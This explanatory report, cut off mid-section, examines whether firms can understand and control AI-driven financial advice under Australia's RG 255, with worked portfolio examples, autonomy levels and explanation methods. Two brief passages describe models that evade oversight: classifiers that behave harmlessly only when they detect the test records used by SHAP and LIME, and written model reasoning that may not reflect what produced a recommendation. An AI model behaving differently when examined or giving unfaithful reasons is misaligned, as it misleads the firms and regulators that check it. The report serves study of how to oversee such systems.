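# Can people still understand and control automated financial advice as AI systems grow more powerful?

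## What must a firm understand and control when software gives its financial advice?

Digital advice, often called robo-advice, is financial product advice that software produces with no human adviser directly involved. A client answers questions on a website or in an app, and the program makes a recommendation, such as a portfolio, a level of insurance cover or an order in which to repay debts. These services spread quickly in Australia from 2014, from both start-ups and established financial firms. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that licenses financial advice there, responded in August 2016 with Regulatory Guide 255 (RG 255), *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients*. The guide covers what a firm should understand about such software, how it should test it and when it should switch it off.

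ASIC wanted the tools to succeed. Only about 20% of adult Australians were seeking personal advice at the time, and the regulator thought software could offer some of the others a cheap and convenient service. It received 38 submissions on its draft before finalising it (ASIC, 2016).

The tools in the guide's examples mostly give the client a questionnaire and sort the answers into a few outcomes. Such software is rule-based, meaning its recommendations follow from rules that people wrote and can read. Advice can now also come from learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and it is not obvious that a firm using them can do everything ASIC asked for in 2016. To judge this, we need to know what ASIC asked for and how much of it is law.

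### Facts, general advice and personal advice

Anyone in the business of giving financial product advice in Australia must hold an Australian financial services (AFS) licence or act as the authorised representative of a firm that holds one, unless an exemption applies. The firm that holds the licence, called the licensee, is responsible for the advice. Whether software needs a licensee depends on the content it gives people.

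Providing only facts does not require a licence. ASIC gives the example of Liam and Joe, whose website lists the features of various financial products without ratings or opinions. Under section 766B of the *Corporations Act 2001*, as reproduced by the online law library AustLII, a recommendation or statement of opinion is financial product advice if its author intends it to influence a decision about a financial product or class of products, or could reasonably be thought to intend this. The advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the client's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other financial product advice is general advice.

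Two more of ASIC's invented companies illustrate the difference between general and personal advice. TechCorp's app recommends four model portfolios and comments on the stocks in them, which is general advice because the app asks users nothing about themselves and leaves them to choose. Digital X gives personal advice because it asks about the client's finances and goals, and its algorithm then matches the client to one of a few portfolios of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares or bonds that trade on a stock exchange like a single share.

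Under the reasonable-person limb of the definition, a program can give personal advice without having considered anything, as long as its users could reasonably think that it had. Parliament has also made a narrow exception that lets a firm ask questions solely to find out whether someone is in a product's target market, and report the result, without giving personal advice.

General and personal advice both need a licence. The heaviest duties apply only to personal advice for retail clients (roughly, ordinary consumers), and the rest of this section covers that kind of advice.

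### Who owes the duties when no human advises

Australia's *Corporations Amendment (Further Future of Financial Advice Measures) Act 2012* placed the duties for personal advice on the "provider", meaning the individual who gives the advice, even if that individual works for a licensee. Software gives advice without such an individual, so section 961(6) treats whoever offers personal advice through a computer program as the provider, who then owes the duties. This is usually a company.

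The law firm Allens (2019) argued that the provider of robo-advice is whoever offers it through the tool, which for a web service probably means whoever owns and runs the website. Allens noted that the people who assemble the tool probably do most of the thinking about which client details should lead to which advice, which could be a reason to hold them responsible instead. It rejected that reading, but conceded that the law "has clearly been drafted with a human in mind".

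ASIC reaches the same result in an example about outsourcing. A licensee pays Company A to build its whole advice platform, including the algorithm. Company A needs no licence because it doesn't advise anyone. The licensee must monitor the algorithm and make sure that the advice meets the client's best interests. A firm can therefore be fully responsible under the law for software it did not write, which partly explains why so much of the guide is about what the firm must know.

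### What the statute requires

The central obligation is the best interests duty, in section 961B: the provider must act in the client's best interests in relation to the advice. The section then lists steps that, if the provider can prove all of them, are enough to satisfy the duty. Lawyers call this list a safe harbour. As AustLII sets them out, the provider must have:

- identified the objectives, financial situation and needs that the client disclosed;
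- identified the subject of the advice, and which of the client's circumstances bear on it;
- made reasonable inquiries where that information was plainly incomplete or wrong;
- assessed whether it had the expertise to advise on the subject, and declined if not;
- reasonably investigated products that might suit, where a product recommendation was on the cards;
- based every judgement on the client's relevant circumstances;
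- taken any other step that would reasonably count as being in the client's best interests.

The safe harbour is a defence, and a provider who falls outside it may still have met the duty, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills stresses in its commentary on a court decision. According to the commentary, both sides in the case accepted that section 961B concerns the process of advising, while section 961G concerns the content of the advice, which must be appropriate to the client. The provider must also warn the client when the advice is based on incomplete or inaccurate information, and must put the client's interests ahead of its own.

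A human adviser can meet several of these steps in conversation, by noticing a hesitation or an odd figure and asking about it. Software can use only the questions and checks built into it. Because the provider has the burden of proving each step, a firm that relies on the safe harbour needs a record of what the tool asked, what the client answered and how the questions led to those answers.

A licensee that breaches any of these duties faces a civil penalty, and a court can order it to compensate the client. The client has six years from the breach to sue. The duty in section 961B looks settled for now. FAAA's *Principles of Good Professional Practice Regulatory Sources* (2026), a reference list for practising advisers, still quotes the section as current law. Professional Planner reported in *Mulino uncommitted to DBFO future as Shield, First Guardian policy response looms* (2026) that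 in July 2026 the responsible minister would not commit to the remaining reforms of advice law.

Section 912A adds general obligations for every licensee, whether its advisers are people or programs. The licensee must do all things necessary to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". It must remain competent to provide them, have adequate financial, technological and human resources, manage conflicts of interest, run a dispute resolution system for retail clients and maintain adequate risk management systems. Firms regulated by the prudential regulator, APRA, are mostly exempt from the resources and risk management requirements. Until March 2019, ASIC could take only administrative action over a breach of section 912A. Since then, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, breaches of the general obligations can also bring civil penalties.

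These words are broad enough to cover poor computer security, as a case against a licensee called RI Advice shows. ASIC took RI to court in August 2020 over its weak defences against cyber attack. Carter Newell's *Lessons from ASIC's cyber security test case* lists failings that included unfiltered email, out-of-date antivirus software, poor password practices and missing back-ups. Section 912A doesn't mention antivirus software, but the parties agreed to declarations that RI had failed to provide its services efficiently, honestly and fairly and had lacked adequate risk management systems. Another law firm, Colin Biggers & Paisley (2022), concluded from the case that only a person with the relevant technical skill can assess whether such systems are adequate, and that a firm can reduce the risk materially but never to zero. The same reasoning would plausibly apply to an untested advice algorithm.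 No section requires a test plan, but a court could still find a firm's risk management systems inadequate without one.

### What ASIC expects on top of the statute

RG 255 fills in the detail. It uses "must" and "required to" for legal obligations, and "expect" and "should" for the ways ASIC thinks a firm would generally meet them. The guide creates no new law. ASIC regards the existing law as technology-neutral, so the same duties apply whether a program or a person gives the advice.

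| Subject | What the law requires | What ASIC expects |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence to provide the licensed services | One responsible manager who meets the training standards for human advisers (here ASIC writes "require") |
| People | Adequate human and technological resources | Someone who understands the algorithm, and someone able to review its advice |
| Risk | Adequate risk management systems | Design documents, a test strategy, control of changes, power to suspend, internal sign-off |
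| Records | Seven years of records showing how personal advice met the best interests duty | Seven years of records describing changes to the algorithm |
| Quality of advice | Advice in the client's best interests and appropriate to the client | Filtering of unsuitable clients, and review of a sample of advice by a qualified person |
| Errors | Written notice to ASIC within 30 days of learning of a reportable breach | No advice until the firm has fixed the defect, and contact with the clients it affected |

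A firm that misses one of ASIC's expectations does not automatically break the law, but ASIC says the firm is more likely to face further inquiry. A firm with another way of complying can approach ASIC and explain it. In practice the expectations probably carry more weight than this suggests, because a firm that uses a different method must be ready to show that it achieves the same result, and because ASIC also decides who gets a licence. ASIC may ask an applicant how it will test its algorithms, how much human review the advice will get and who on the staff understands the technology.

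A person who gives personal financial advice must generally have a bachelor's degree or equivalent, pass an exam, complete a professional year, continue training and follow a code of ethics. These standards apply only to natural persons, so they do not cover software. ASIC therefore requires a digital advice firm to have at least one responsible manager who meets them, though that manager may never speak to a client. Responsible managers are the people a licensee names to show that it is competent, and they make the significant day-to-day decisions about its services. The statute requires only competence, which ASIC interprets as requiring a manager with these qualifications.

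ASIC says a firm should have at least one person with a general understanding of the technology. That person need not be able to read the code, but the firm should have people who understand the "rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms". That means they should know why the tool recommends what it does, how it might go wrong and for whom, and which answers lead to which recommendation. A firm may outsource building the algorithm and even reviewing its advice, but its own staff still have to understand the algorithm. The person who reviews the advice need not be the one who understands the technology, and could be an experienced adviser who is not a software specialist.

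ASIC expects a firm to document its algorithm's purpose, scope and design, with decision trees or decision rules "where relevant". (A decision tree is a diagram in which each answer leads to the next question or to an outcome.) It also expects a documented test strategy with test plans, test cases, results and a record of how the firm resolved any defects. The firm should test the algorithm robustly before the first client receives advice, and regularly afterwards. How much documentation and testing a firm needs depends on the nature, scale and complexity of its business, so a two-person start-up with one narrow tool can do less than a bank.

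Once the tool is running, the firm should control every change to the algorithm, keep unauthorised people away from it and be able to describe all changes over the past seven years. ASIC suggests storing each version electronically. The firm should also review the algorithm when outside conditions change, such as the market or the law. If the firm finds an error that is likely to cost clients money or breach the Corporations Act, it should be able to suspend the advice until it has fixed the error, and should do so. Suspension alone is unlikely to be enough, because clients may already have acted on bad advice, and the firm then has to find and compensate them.

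A suitably qualified person should review a sample of the advice for compliance with the law. ASIC wants frequent reviews at the start, closer scrutiny after any change, and a mix of periodic and random checks after that. It warns against treating reviews as a "tick-a-box" exercise. Reviewers should use their judgement and may need information from outside the file. An internal sign-off should also confirm that people have carried out the testing, record-keeping and other steps.

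ASIC has made only minor updates to this guidance, in 2021 and 2022. In September 2026, its web page for the guide, *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), still showed the original issue date.

### A client with $7,500

ASIC gives the example of a client who wants to invest $7,500 in cash savings and chooses an online tool from a company called ABC. The tool advises only on building a portfolio of ETFs, and ABC makes that clear at the start. The tool doesn't advise on whether to repay debt, save for coming expenses, add to superannuation (Australia's retirement savings system), buy alternative investments or keep a cash reserve, though it offers some general information on the benefits of each. The client consents to this limited scope through a pop-up message, then answers questions about their circumstances. The answers fit what the tool offers, so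 the client can receive ETF advice.

In ASIC's opinion, this advice is appropriate and in the client's best interests. ABC was clear about what it does and does not do, explained the consequences, obtained consent, reminded the client of the limits at key points and checked whether the tool suited the client. That last check is important because the tool should have turned the client away if ETFs had been wrong for them. ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a tool that advises everybody.

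ASIC does not describe the rules inside ABC's tool. Here is an invented set, much simpler than a real firm would need, in which the client picks every answer from a fixed menu:

1. If the client wants advice on anything besides ETFs, stop.
2. If the client will need the money within three years, stop.
3. If the client carries credit card debt from month to month, stop, and show information about repaying it.
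4. Give 1 point if the client will need the money in three to five years, 2 points for five to ten years and 3 points for later. Then ask what the client would do if the portfolio lost a fifth of its value, and add 0 points for selling, 2 for holding and 3 for buying more.
5. For a score of 1 or 2, recommend the Cautious portfolio (30% share ETFs, 70% bond ETFs). For 3 or 4, recommend Balanced (60% and 40%). For 5 or 6, recommend Growth (85% and 15%).

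Suppose that the client wants only ETF advice, expects to need the money in about eight years, has no card debt and would hold on through a fall. Rules 1 to 3 let the client through. Rule 4 gives 2 points for time and 2 for temperament, and under rule 5 a score of 4 means Balanced: $4,500 in share ETFs and $3,000 in bond ETFs. Anyone at ABC with the client's answers and the list can retrace this in a minute, and can tell the client which answer would have changed the result. (Buying more in a fall would have made the score 5 and the portfolio Growth.)

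The software is just as easy to test. There are two possible answers on topic, four on time, two on debt and three on the fall in value, which makes 48 combinations. A tester can work out the right outcome for each from the list and run all 48 through the software. Thirty-nine should end in a refusal and nine in a portfolio. Suppose a programming mistake sends a score of 4 to Growth. Two of the 48 results would be wrong, including the one for the $7,500 client, who would get $6,375 in shares and $1,125 in bonds. The tester would find the fault without reading any code, which is how ASIC can ask for knowledge of the rules and not of the programming.

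Such testing cannot reveal faults in the list itself, because the software is correctly following the list. Suppose a reviewer checks the client's file at random, phones the client and learns that the $7,500 is all the client has and that the client's work is casual. None of the five rules deals with money for emergencies. ABC did tell the client that it gives no advice on cash reserves, and in ASIC's example a disclosure like that counts in the firm's favour. But ASIC also expects a tool to filter out people for whom the advice is inappropriate, and that arguably includes someone who may have to sell when the market is down. A reviewer could reasonably decide either way, which is presumably why ASIC wants reviewers to use judgement.

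If ABC agrees with the client, it adds a rule to stop if the investment would leave the client with less than three months' living expenses in cash. The firm suspends the advice while it makes the change, stores the old version, records who changed what and why, and runs the tests again. The extra yes-or-no question brings the number of combinations to 96, of which still only nine should lead to a portfolio. Someone signs off the change, and reviewers check the next batch of files more closely. Earlier clients are harder to deal with because ABC never asked about their other savings. It cannot tell from its records which of them had none, so it will have to contact everyone who received a portfolio.

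A real tool would need much more, such as a way to handle contradictory answers. ASIC would have the firm point out the contradiction and let the client correct it, contact the client, or turn the client away. A tool that ignored mortgages would have to tell the client so and ask whether the client wanted advice on repaying one. If the client said yes, the session should end. Each of these adds a line to the list, but a patient person could still follow one client through a list of hundreds of lines.

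Some of what ASIC asks for would apply to software of any design. A firm can switch off a program it does not understand and keep seven years of files on it. Other duties seem to assume that the software has rules people can read. In this example, the tester needed the list of rules to know the right answer, the reviewer needed it to see what was missing, and the programmer needed it to change one thing and leave the rest alone.

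## What changes when a learning system gives the advice?

A learning system has no list like ABC's. Its developers choose the examples and the training method, and training produces a huge set of numbers that nobody wrote or can read as rules. Large language models, the learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, matter most for retail advice because they can discuss a person's money in ordinary language, without a questionnaire.

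### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one small piece at a time:

1. The software collects the text the model will work from: the firm's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or account data the firm has attached.
2. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts them to numbers.
3. The model combines these numbers with its own stored numbers, called weights (often many billions of them), and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
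4. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw.
5. It adds the token to the text and returns to step 3 until the answer is complete.

Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, adjusting them slightly after each guess. They then train it on good answers and on people's ratings, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Its ability to answer questions about debt or ETFs is spread across the weights. A firm can write "do not advise on debt" in the model's instructions, and a good model will usually comply, but the instruction only shifts the probabilities in step 3. ABC's program, by contrast, cannot skip its rule about card debt.

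Suppose ABC replaces its tool with a language model. When the model names a portfolio in its answer, it has a 62% chance of choosing Balanced, 25% Cautious, 8% Growth and 5% a savings account (these figures are invented). If 100 clients typed identical words, it would recommend Balanced to about 62 of them and Cautious to about 25. The rest of each answer would follow from that choice, usually with a fluent justification.

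A setting called temperature controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the software squares each probability before rescaling, which lifts Balanced to 84% and cuts Cautious to 14%. As *T* approaches zero, Balanced comes up every time. (Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so in practice chance enters at thousands of small steps.)

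The same client can therefore get different answers on Monday and Thursday. The model's random draw of words may come out differently, or the client may describe the same facts in other words. The system may fetch newer market data. The firm may have edited its instructions, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Setting the temperature to zero addresses only the random draw, and not always completely, because tiny rounding differences in the supplier's computers can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied. A firm that runs its own frozen copy of a model can, with care, get identical output from identical input, but two conversations seldom have identical wording.

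Human advisers vary too, and section 961B does not require two similar clients to receive the same portfolio. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) accepts variation in drafting or analysis but finds it harder to justify where a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another. Variation also weakens testing, because a good answer in a test is only partial evidence that the system will answer well later.

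### Four ways to build the tool

How much this affects a licensee depends on which parts of the tool are learned. A rule-based tool like ABC's has no learned parts, and staff can read every question, rule and outcome.

A learned scorer keeps the rules but uses a trained model for one judgement. For example, ABC might keep its three portfolios and its rules for turning people away, but replace the points in rule 4 with a model that uses past clients' records to predict how well someone will cope with a loss. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) explains that such a model is trained on past data and the known outcomes, adjusting its parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes.

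The rules around the score stay readable, and sometimes the score does too. A statistical formula with one weight per answer is as easy to follow as ABC's points, but a neural network with millions of weights is not. ABC could still check everything a neural network does if clients chose their answers from a menu. Only nine combinations of answers get past rules 1 to 3, so ABC could run all nine and write down the scores. It would then know exactly what the tool will do for every client, though not why. There are too many combinations to run once the model also takes in income, age and years of bank transactions. *Wealth Wizards launches AI white-label robo-adviser*, in Professional Adviser, describes Turo, an older product that aimed to do more than produce a score. Its maker said it could learn from an advice firm's existing compliant cases and match that firm's approach.

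Another option is a conversational front end, in which a language model talks to the client and a rule-based engine produces the advice. For example, if the client types that the money is for a daughter who starts high school in about eight years, the model records "five to ten years" and passes it to the engine. People can read the engine's rules and compare the recorded answers with the transcript, but they cannot read the process that turned the conversation into those answers. If a client says they pay off the card "most months" and the model records "no debt", the engine will apply its rules correctly to inaccurate information. ABC could reduce this risk by asking the client to confirm the recorded answers before the engine runs.

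*The real AI winners in financial services won't be ChatGPT or Gemini*, in IFA Magazine, reports an industry proposal to divide the work between companies in a similar way. A general chatbot would talk to the consumer and pass financial questions to specialist regulated systems, which would make the recommendation. One of the proposal's tests for these systems is that the same inputs must always give the same outputs. A rule-based engine passes easily, but the tool as a whole passes only if the language model records the same answers every time it processes the same conversation.

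Evergreen.ai, an American advice app, partly follows this approach. Its founder, Bill Harris, told The Daily Upside, for *New AI Tool Aims to Replace Advisors*, that the app cites its sources and uses a "calculation engine" for more mathematical answers. This should make the sums reliable, but it doesn't establish which part of the app chooses what to recommend. A conversational front end differs from the last of the four designs in which part makes that choice.

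In that design, which we call a deciding model, the language model itself chooses the recommendation. If it also carries out the recommendation, it is an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through other software. An agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases or payment systems, checks the results and changes its approach. Mills warns that companies also apply the word "agentic" to older rule-based workflows with little autonomy. The firm can read its instructions to the model, the transcript, any documents the model used and a log of what the model did. It can also read the model's written reasons, but these are further output from the same process and may not describe what produced the recommendation.

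### The $7,500 client again

Suppose ABC rebuilds its service as a deciding model. ABC instructs the model to advise only on ETFs, to choose between Cautious, Balanced and Growth, and to turn away anyone who carries card debt from month to month. A client with $7,500 writes that they want the money to grow, won't need it for about eight years and wouldn't sell if the market fell. They add that they owe $3,000 on a credit card but are "getting on top of it".

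The old tool would have asked about card debt, received a yes and stopped. The new one has a vague remark to interpret, and several things could happen:

- The model treats the debt as more or less dealt with and recommends Balanced for the whole $7,500.
- It asks whether the client carries the debt from month to month, and ends the session when the client says yes.
- It asks for the interest rate, which is 20%, and points out that clearing the card would save about $600 over a year, whereas $3,000 in a portfolio returning 6% would earn about $180. It suggests paying off the card and investing the other $4,500.

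The suggestion to clear the card is probably the most useful answer for the client, but it is awkward for ABC because the firm told the client that its service does not cover debt, and ASIC expects it to filter out people who want advice outside the scope. ABC would also struggle to argue that the suggestion was just a friendly remark and not personal advice. In an ASIC example, a client called Suki uses a tool that recommends no specific products and only helps her with repaying debt, saving, insurance cover and the like. ASIC regards this as personal advice, and the company must give her a Statement of Advice, the formal document that records it.

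ABC would therefore have to defend its advice on the debt as well as the ETFs, including whether it asked the client about other debts and what they would live on if they lost their job. ABC never intended to discuss debt, so nobody there chose the questions for that conversation. The client may also ask whether the $4,500 should go into superannuation, and a language model can produce a plausible answer to that too. A fixed menu restricts the client to the topics it lists, whereas in a conversation the limits on scope depend on how reliably the model follows its instructions.

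ASIC describes a good way to handle clients an automated tool isn't suited to. In its example, the company XYZ runs a tool that filters out a client with a complicated superannuation question and alerts a human adviser, who can see what the client entered and takes over. A model that decides what to advise could do the same, provided it can detect when a client needs a human adviser.

Open conversation also has an advantage. In the earlier version of this example, ABC learned only from a reviewer's phone call that the client had no other savings. A client chatting freely might mention this, either unprompted or in reply to a good model's question.

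Mistakes have bigger consequences if ABC connects the model to the client's accounts. The model could then pay $3,000 to the card company and buy the ETFs, perhaps after the client taps a button to agree. Suppose the client forgot to mention that the card's interest-free period had ten months left. ABC would then have to sort out a payment and several trades as well as correct the recommendation.

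### Which of ASIC's expectations come under strain

The example shows what happens when a system has no written rules, accepts open-ended input and gives variable output. Drift, updates and the system's actions also affect what a firm can control.

Model drift is a change in how well a system performs because its clients, markets or laws have changed. It affects rule-based tools too. A change in tax law could make one of ABC's rules wrong overnight, but an employee can search the list of rules for those the new law affects. A learned system may have learned the old law in training, and the firm can't look up where, so it has to check the system's answers to see whether they still reflect the old law.

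An update changes the model itself. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and hundreds of smaller variants between starting his review in late 2025 and publishing it in July 2026. He also describes models that keep learning from new data after release. These would be harder to test and audit because the system a firm is running would no longer be quite the one it approved. Many of these changes start outside the licensee. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of financial firms had built internal workflows on models from outside suppliers.

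Action means the system does something in the world, such as paying a bill or selling shares. Software with no learned part can do this too, but an agent also chooses the steps, so the firm may not know in advance which accounts or products the agent will use.

| Property | Designs that have it | Expectation in RG 255 that it strains |
|---|---|---|
| No written rules | Learned scorer, conversational front end (in part), deciding model | Staff who understand the "rationale, risks and rules"; design documents |
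| Open-ended input | Conversational front end, deciding model | Filtering of unsuitable clients; test cases that cover what clients may say |
| Variable output | Conversational front end, deciding model | Test results the firm can rely on; review of a sample of advice |
| Drift | All four | Regular testing, and review when the market or law changes |
| Updates | All four, but hardest to control where a supplier owns the model | Control of changes; seven years of records describing them |
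| Action | Any design with access to accounts, above all an agent | Suspension before clients lose money; contact and compensation afterwards |

### How much the system does alone

Mills places AI systems on a five-level spectrum of autonomy and names each level after the role left to the human. The examples below are adapted from his.

| Level | Human role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | An adviser has AI summarise a client's details or draft a letter explaining why the advice is suitable |
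| 2 | Collaborator, who works alongside it | A customer and a chatbot build a savings plan step by step |
| 3 | Consultant, who guides it and makes the decision | AI compares products across the market and recommends one, and an adviser signs off |
| 4 | Approver, who authorises what it has prepared | An agent switches the customer's savings account, with the customer's permission at each step |
| 5 | Observer, who monitors the results | An agent moves money between providers and pays bills within agreed limits |

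Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and he uses the levels to show how the risks change. At level 1, the main worries are accuracy and whether people rely too much on the output. By level 5, they include consent, accountability and how customers get compensation, because no human makes the individual decisions.

The human in these examples is sometimes an adviser and sometimes the customer. In digital advice it is usually the customer, so at level 4 the person approving a transfer may have come for help because they didn't know what to do. Their approval gives the firm consent, but it is a poor substitute for a check by a qualified person.

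A tool's level is also a poor guide to whether anyone can read its rules. ABC's original tool is at about level 3 because it makes a recommendation and the client decides. If ABC let it rebalance portfolios every quarter without asking, it would move to level 5, but every rule would still be on the list. A deciding model that only answers questions would stay at level 3 even though nobody could read how it chose. The hardest case for a licensee is a deciding model at level 4 or 5, because the firm cannot retrace the decision and the money has already moved.

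### How far firms have gone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 81% were adopting AI at some level. Just over half (52%) were adopting AI agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Mills, who cites the survey, notes that agents were effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier and that most current deployments are limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

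Far fewer firms use AI for financial advice than for other purposes. Only 34% of the financial technology start-ups and 37% of the traditional institutions reported using AI in professional financial advice, including pilots, compared with 82% and 67% for customer support. The advice figures cover both AI that drafts notes for a human adviser and AI that advises the client, so the share of firms offering digital advice in which a model decides what to recommend is presumably much smaller.

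These figures need some caution because firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves. The centre acknowledges that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. But the answers are at least eight months old, and adoption has probably grown since. In another survey, Deloitte found that 71% of financial services companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while only 23% of respondents had a mature model for governing them.

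The companies that sell AI to the industry report more autonomy. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 143 of them about the most autonomous product they offered, 24% said it was fully autonomous and another 26% said it acted by itself while a human could intervene. These figures cover every kind of financial work, including fraud checks and document processing, and they measure what the products allow. A bank may buy an autonomous product and still require an employee to approve everything it does.

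Products on the market range across the spectrum. Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors, launched on 14 September 2026, helps human advisers prepare for meetings, review portfolios and handle follow-up work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool*. That puts it at level 1 or 2. Some banks are offering AI assistants directly to customers. Citi released one called Sky in April 2026. Lloyds announced a plan to put an assistant in its mobile app from early 2026, and FinTech Global's *Lloyds unveils UK's first AI financial assistant* reported that it would offer savings advice, investment guidance and insights into spending. Lloyds has more than 21 million app customers, so a fault in an assistant like this could quickly affect many people.

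On 6 October 2026, the American investing platform M1 went further in removing people by launching M1 Advisor, an AI financial adviser for households that wealth managers turn away. Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, reports that the firm is registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, advises on more than $1 billion of client assets and has no human financial advisers. The label "AI financial adviser" could describe a chat interface to other software that makes the decisions, or a model that makes them itself, and the client would see much the same chat window either way. A regulator would have to ask which part of the software picks the investments.

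At the most automated end, the American platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents, which can carry out trading strategies according to set criteria. The customer is then little more than an observer, and the agent may come from outside the platform.

Tal Schwartz, whose company sells an AI investment strategist, told The Daily Upside that most of what firms are rolling out either produces research for advisers or makes recommendations but leaves the final decision to humans (*ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients' Bank Accounts*). He has a commercial interest in presenting his product as more advanced than others, but his description fits the survey results.

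### How quickly the systems are improving

How long this remains true depends partly on what the models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mills cites its estimates of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The length therefore doubled roughly every three months, faster than the longer-run rate in his account of about every seven months.

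These figures are a poor forecast for financial advice because they come from software tasks, whose results can often be checked, while a retirement plan may take decades to prove right or wrong. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for a licensee, and the tasks that a model can complete with, say, 99% reliability are much shorter. The trend is still relevant to what firms will be tempted to delegate. Reviewing a portfolio, comparing the alternatives and preparing the trades might take a human adviser a few hours, and software agents can already complete some tasks of that length.

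## Can anyone at the firm explain why the system gave its advice?

However much a firm delegates to software, ASIC expects its staff to understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm. Understanding could mean any of these:

- knowing the mechanism, which is how the software gets from a client's answers to a recommendation, step by step;
- knowing the reasons, which is why this client received this recommendation and what would have changed it;
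- knowing the behaviour, which is what the system tends to recommend to which clients, and where it goes wrong.

Anyone who knew the five rules in ABC's original tool could tell how it worked, why it gave its advice and what it would advise next. With a learning system, a person can know one of these things without knowing the others. An engineer can know exactly how a language model multiplies and adds its numbers and have no idea why it told one client to ignore a card debt. An adviser who has read a few thousand of its conversations may predict its advice quite well without knowing any of the arithmetic.

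### What ASIC's wording could require

ASIC asks for only a general understanding of the technology, so nobody at ABC has to explain every multiplication. "Risks" clearly refers to the system's behaviour. "Rationale" can refer to its design, such as why ABC thinks ETF portfolios suit the clients it accepts, which staff can still explain. "Rules" is harder to apply, because nobody wrote any for a model that decides the advice itself.

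An explanation could refer to the firm's instructions to the model or to patterns in what the model does. Suppose ABC instructs its model to turn away anyone who carries credit card debt from month to month. The model turns away 96% of clients who mention such debt plainly and 70% of those who mention it vaguely (invented figures). Staff can learn what ABC intended from the instruction, but they need the percentages to know what happens to clients, so a firm should probably be able to state both.

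This would arguably be enough. ASIC wants decision trees or rules in the design documents only "where relevant", which suggests it didn't think every algorithm would have them. It also wants someone at the firm to understand the technology because, without such a person, clients are more likely to get poor advice and the firm's systems are more likely to have problems. Knowing the system's behaviour well addresses both risks. But the guide describes the rules as something behind the algorithm that staff can learn, and a table of past results only records the system's output. A firm that wanted to rely on such a table would be wise to talk to ASIC first.

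The statute emphasises reasons more. To use the safe harbour for the best interests duty, a provider must prove that it based every judgement on the client's relevant circumstances. When a model makes those judgements, the provider needs some evidence of what led to a particular recommendation. That evidence could come from methods that score the influence of each input, the model's own written reasoning, or research into the model's internal workings.

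### Scoring the influence of each input

Attribution methods divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. One of the best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose ABC has a learned scorer that estimates how likely a client is to stay invested through a market fall. It uses the client's answers to two questions, when they need the money and what they expect to do in a fall. The $7,500 client answered "about eight years" and "hold". To see what each answer contributed, ABC runs the scorer with neither answer, with each alone, and with both. When an answer is left out, ABC substitutes other people's answers and averages the resulting scores.

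| Answers supplied | Estimated chance of holding on |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Eight years only | 60% |
| "Hold" only | 64% |
| Both | 82% |

If ABC adds the eight years first, the estimate rises by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. If it adds them second, the estimate rises by 18, from 64% to 82%. Their Shapley value is the average of the two, 14 points. Adding "hold" raises the estimate by 14 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 18. The two Shapley values add up to 32 points, the full rise from 50% to 82%. ABC could tell the client that both answers raised the estimate and that the one about market falls raised it slightly more.

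The result depends on whose answers replace the missing ones. Suppose ABC uses answers from its existing clients, most of whom are patient investors, and the four estimates become 70%, 72%, 80% and 82%. The eight years now contribute 2 points and "hold" contributes 10. Both calculations are correct for the same scorer and client, but they compare the client with different groups. Neither calculation shows why eight years raises the score, or whether it should.

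The number of combinations also doubles with each added input. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts.

A dishonest builder can also fool these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes classifiers that discriminated by race on real people's records but followed a harmless rule when they detected the artificial records the methods generate. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. A licensee should therefore be wary of an explanation tool from the same company as the model.

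For a conversation, a score for each word is not much use, so it makes more sense to change one fact and run the conversation again. ABC could take the transcript of the client who owed $3,000 on a card, delete the remark about the debt, and run the original and edited versions 100 times each. If the model recommends Balanced 60 times with the debt and 62 times without it, the debt can't have mattered much, even if the written advice discusses it thoughtfully. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 between two sets of 100 runs, so ABC would need thousands of runs to detect a small effect. This test gives ABC decent evidence about the reasons for the advice without seeing inside the model.

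### The model's own written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. It looks like an ideal file note because anyone can read it and it discusses the client's circumstances. Researchers can test whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

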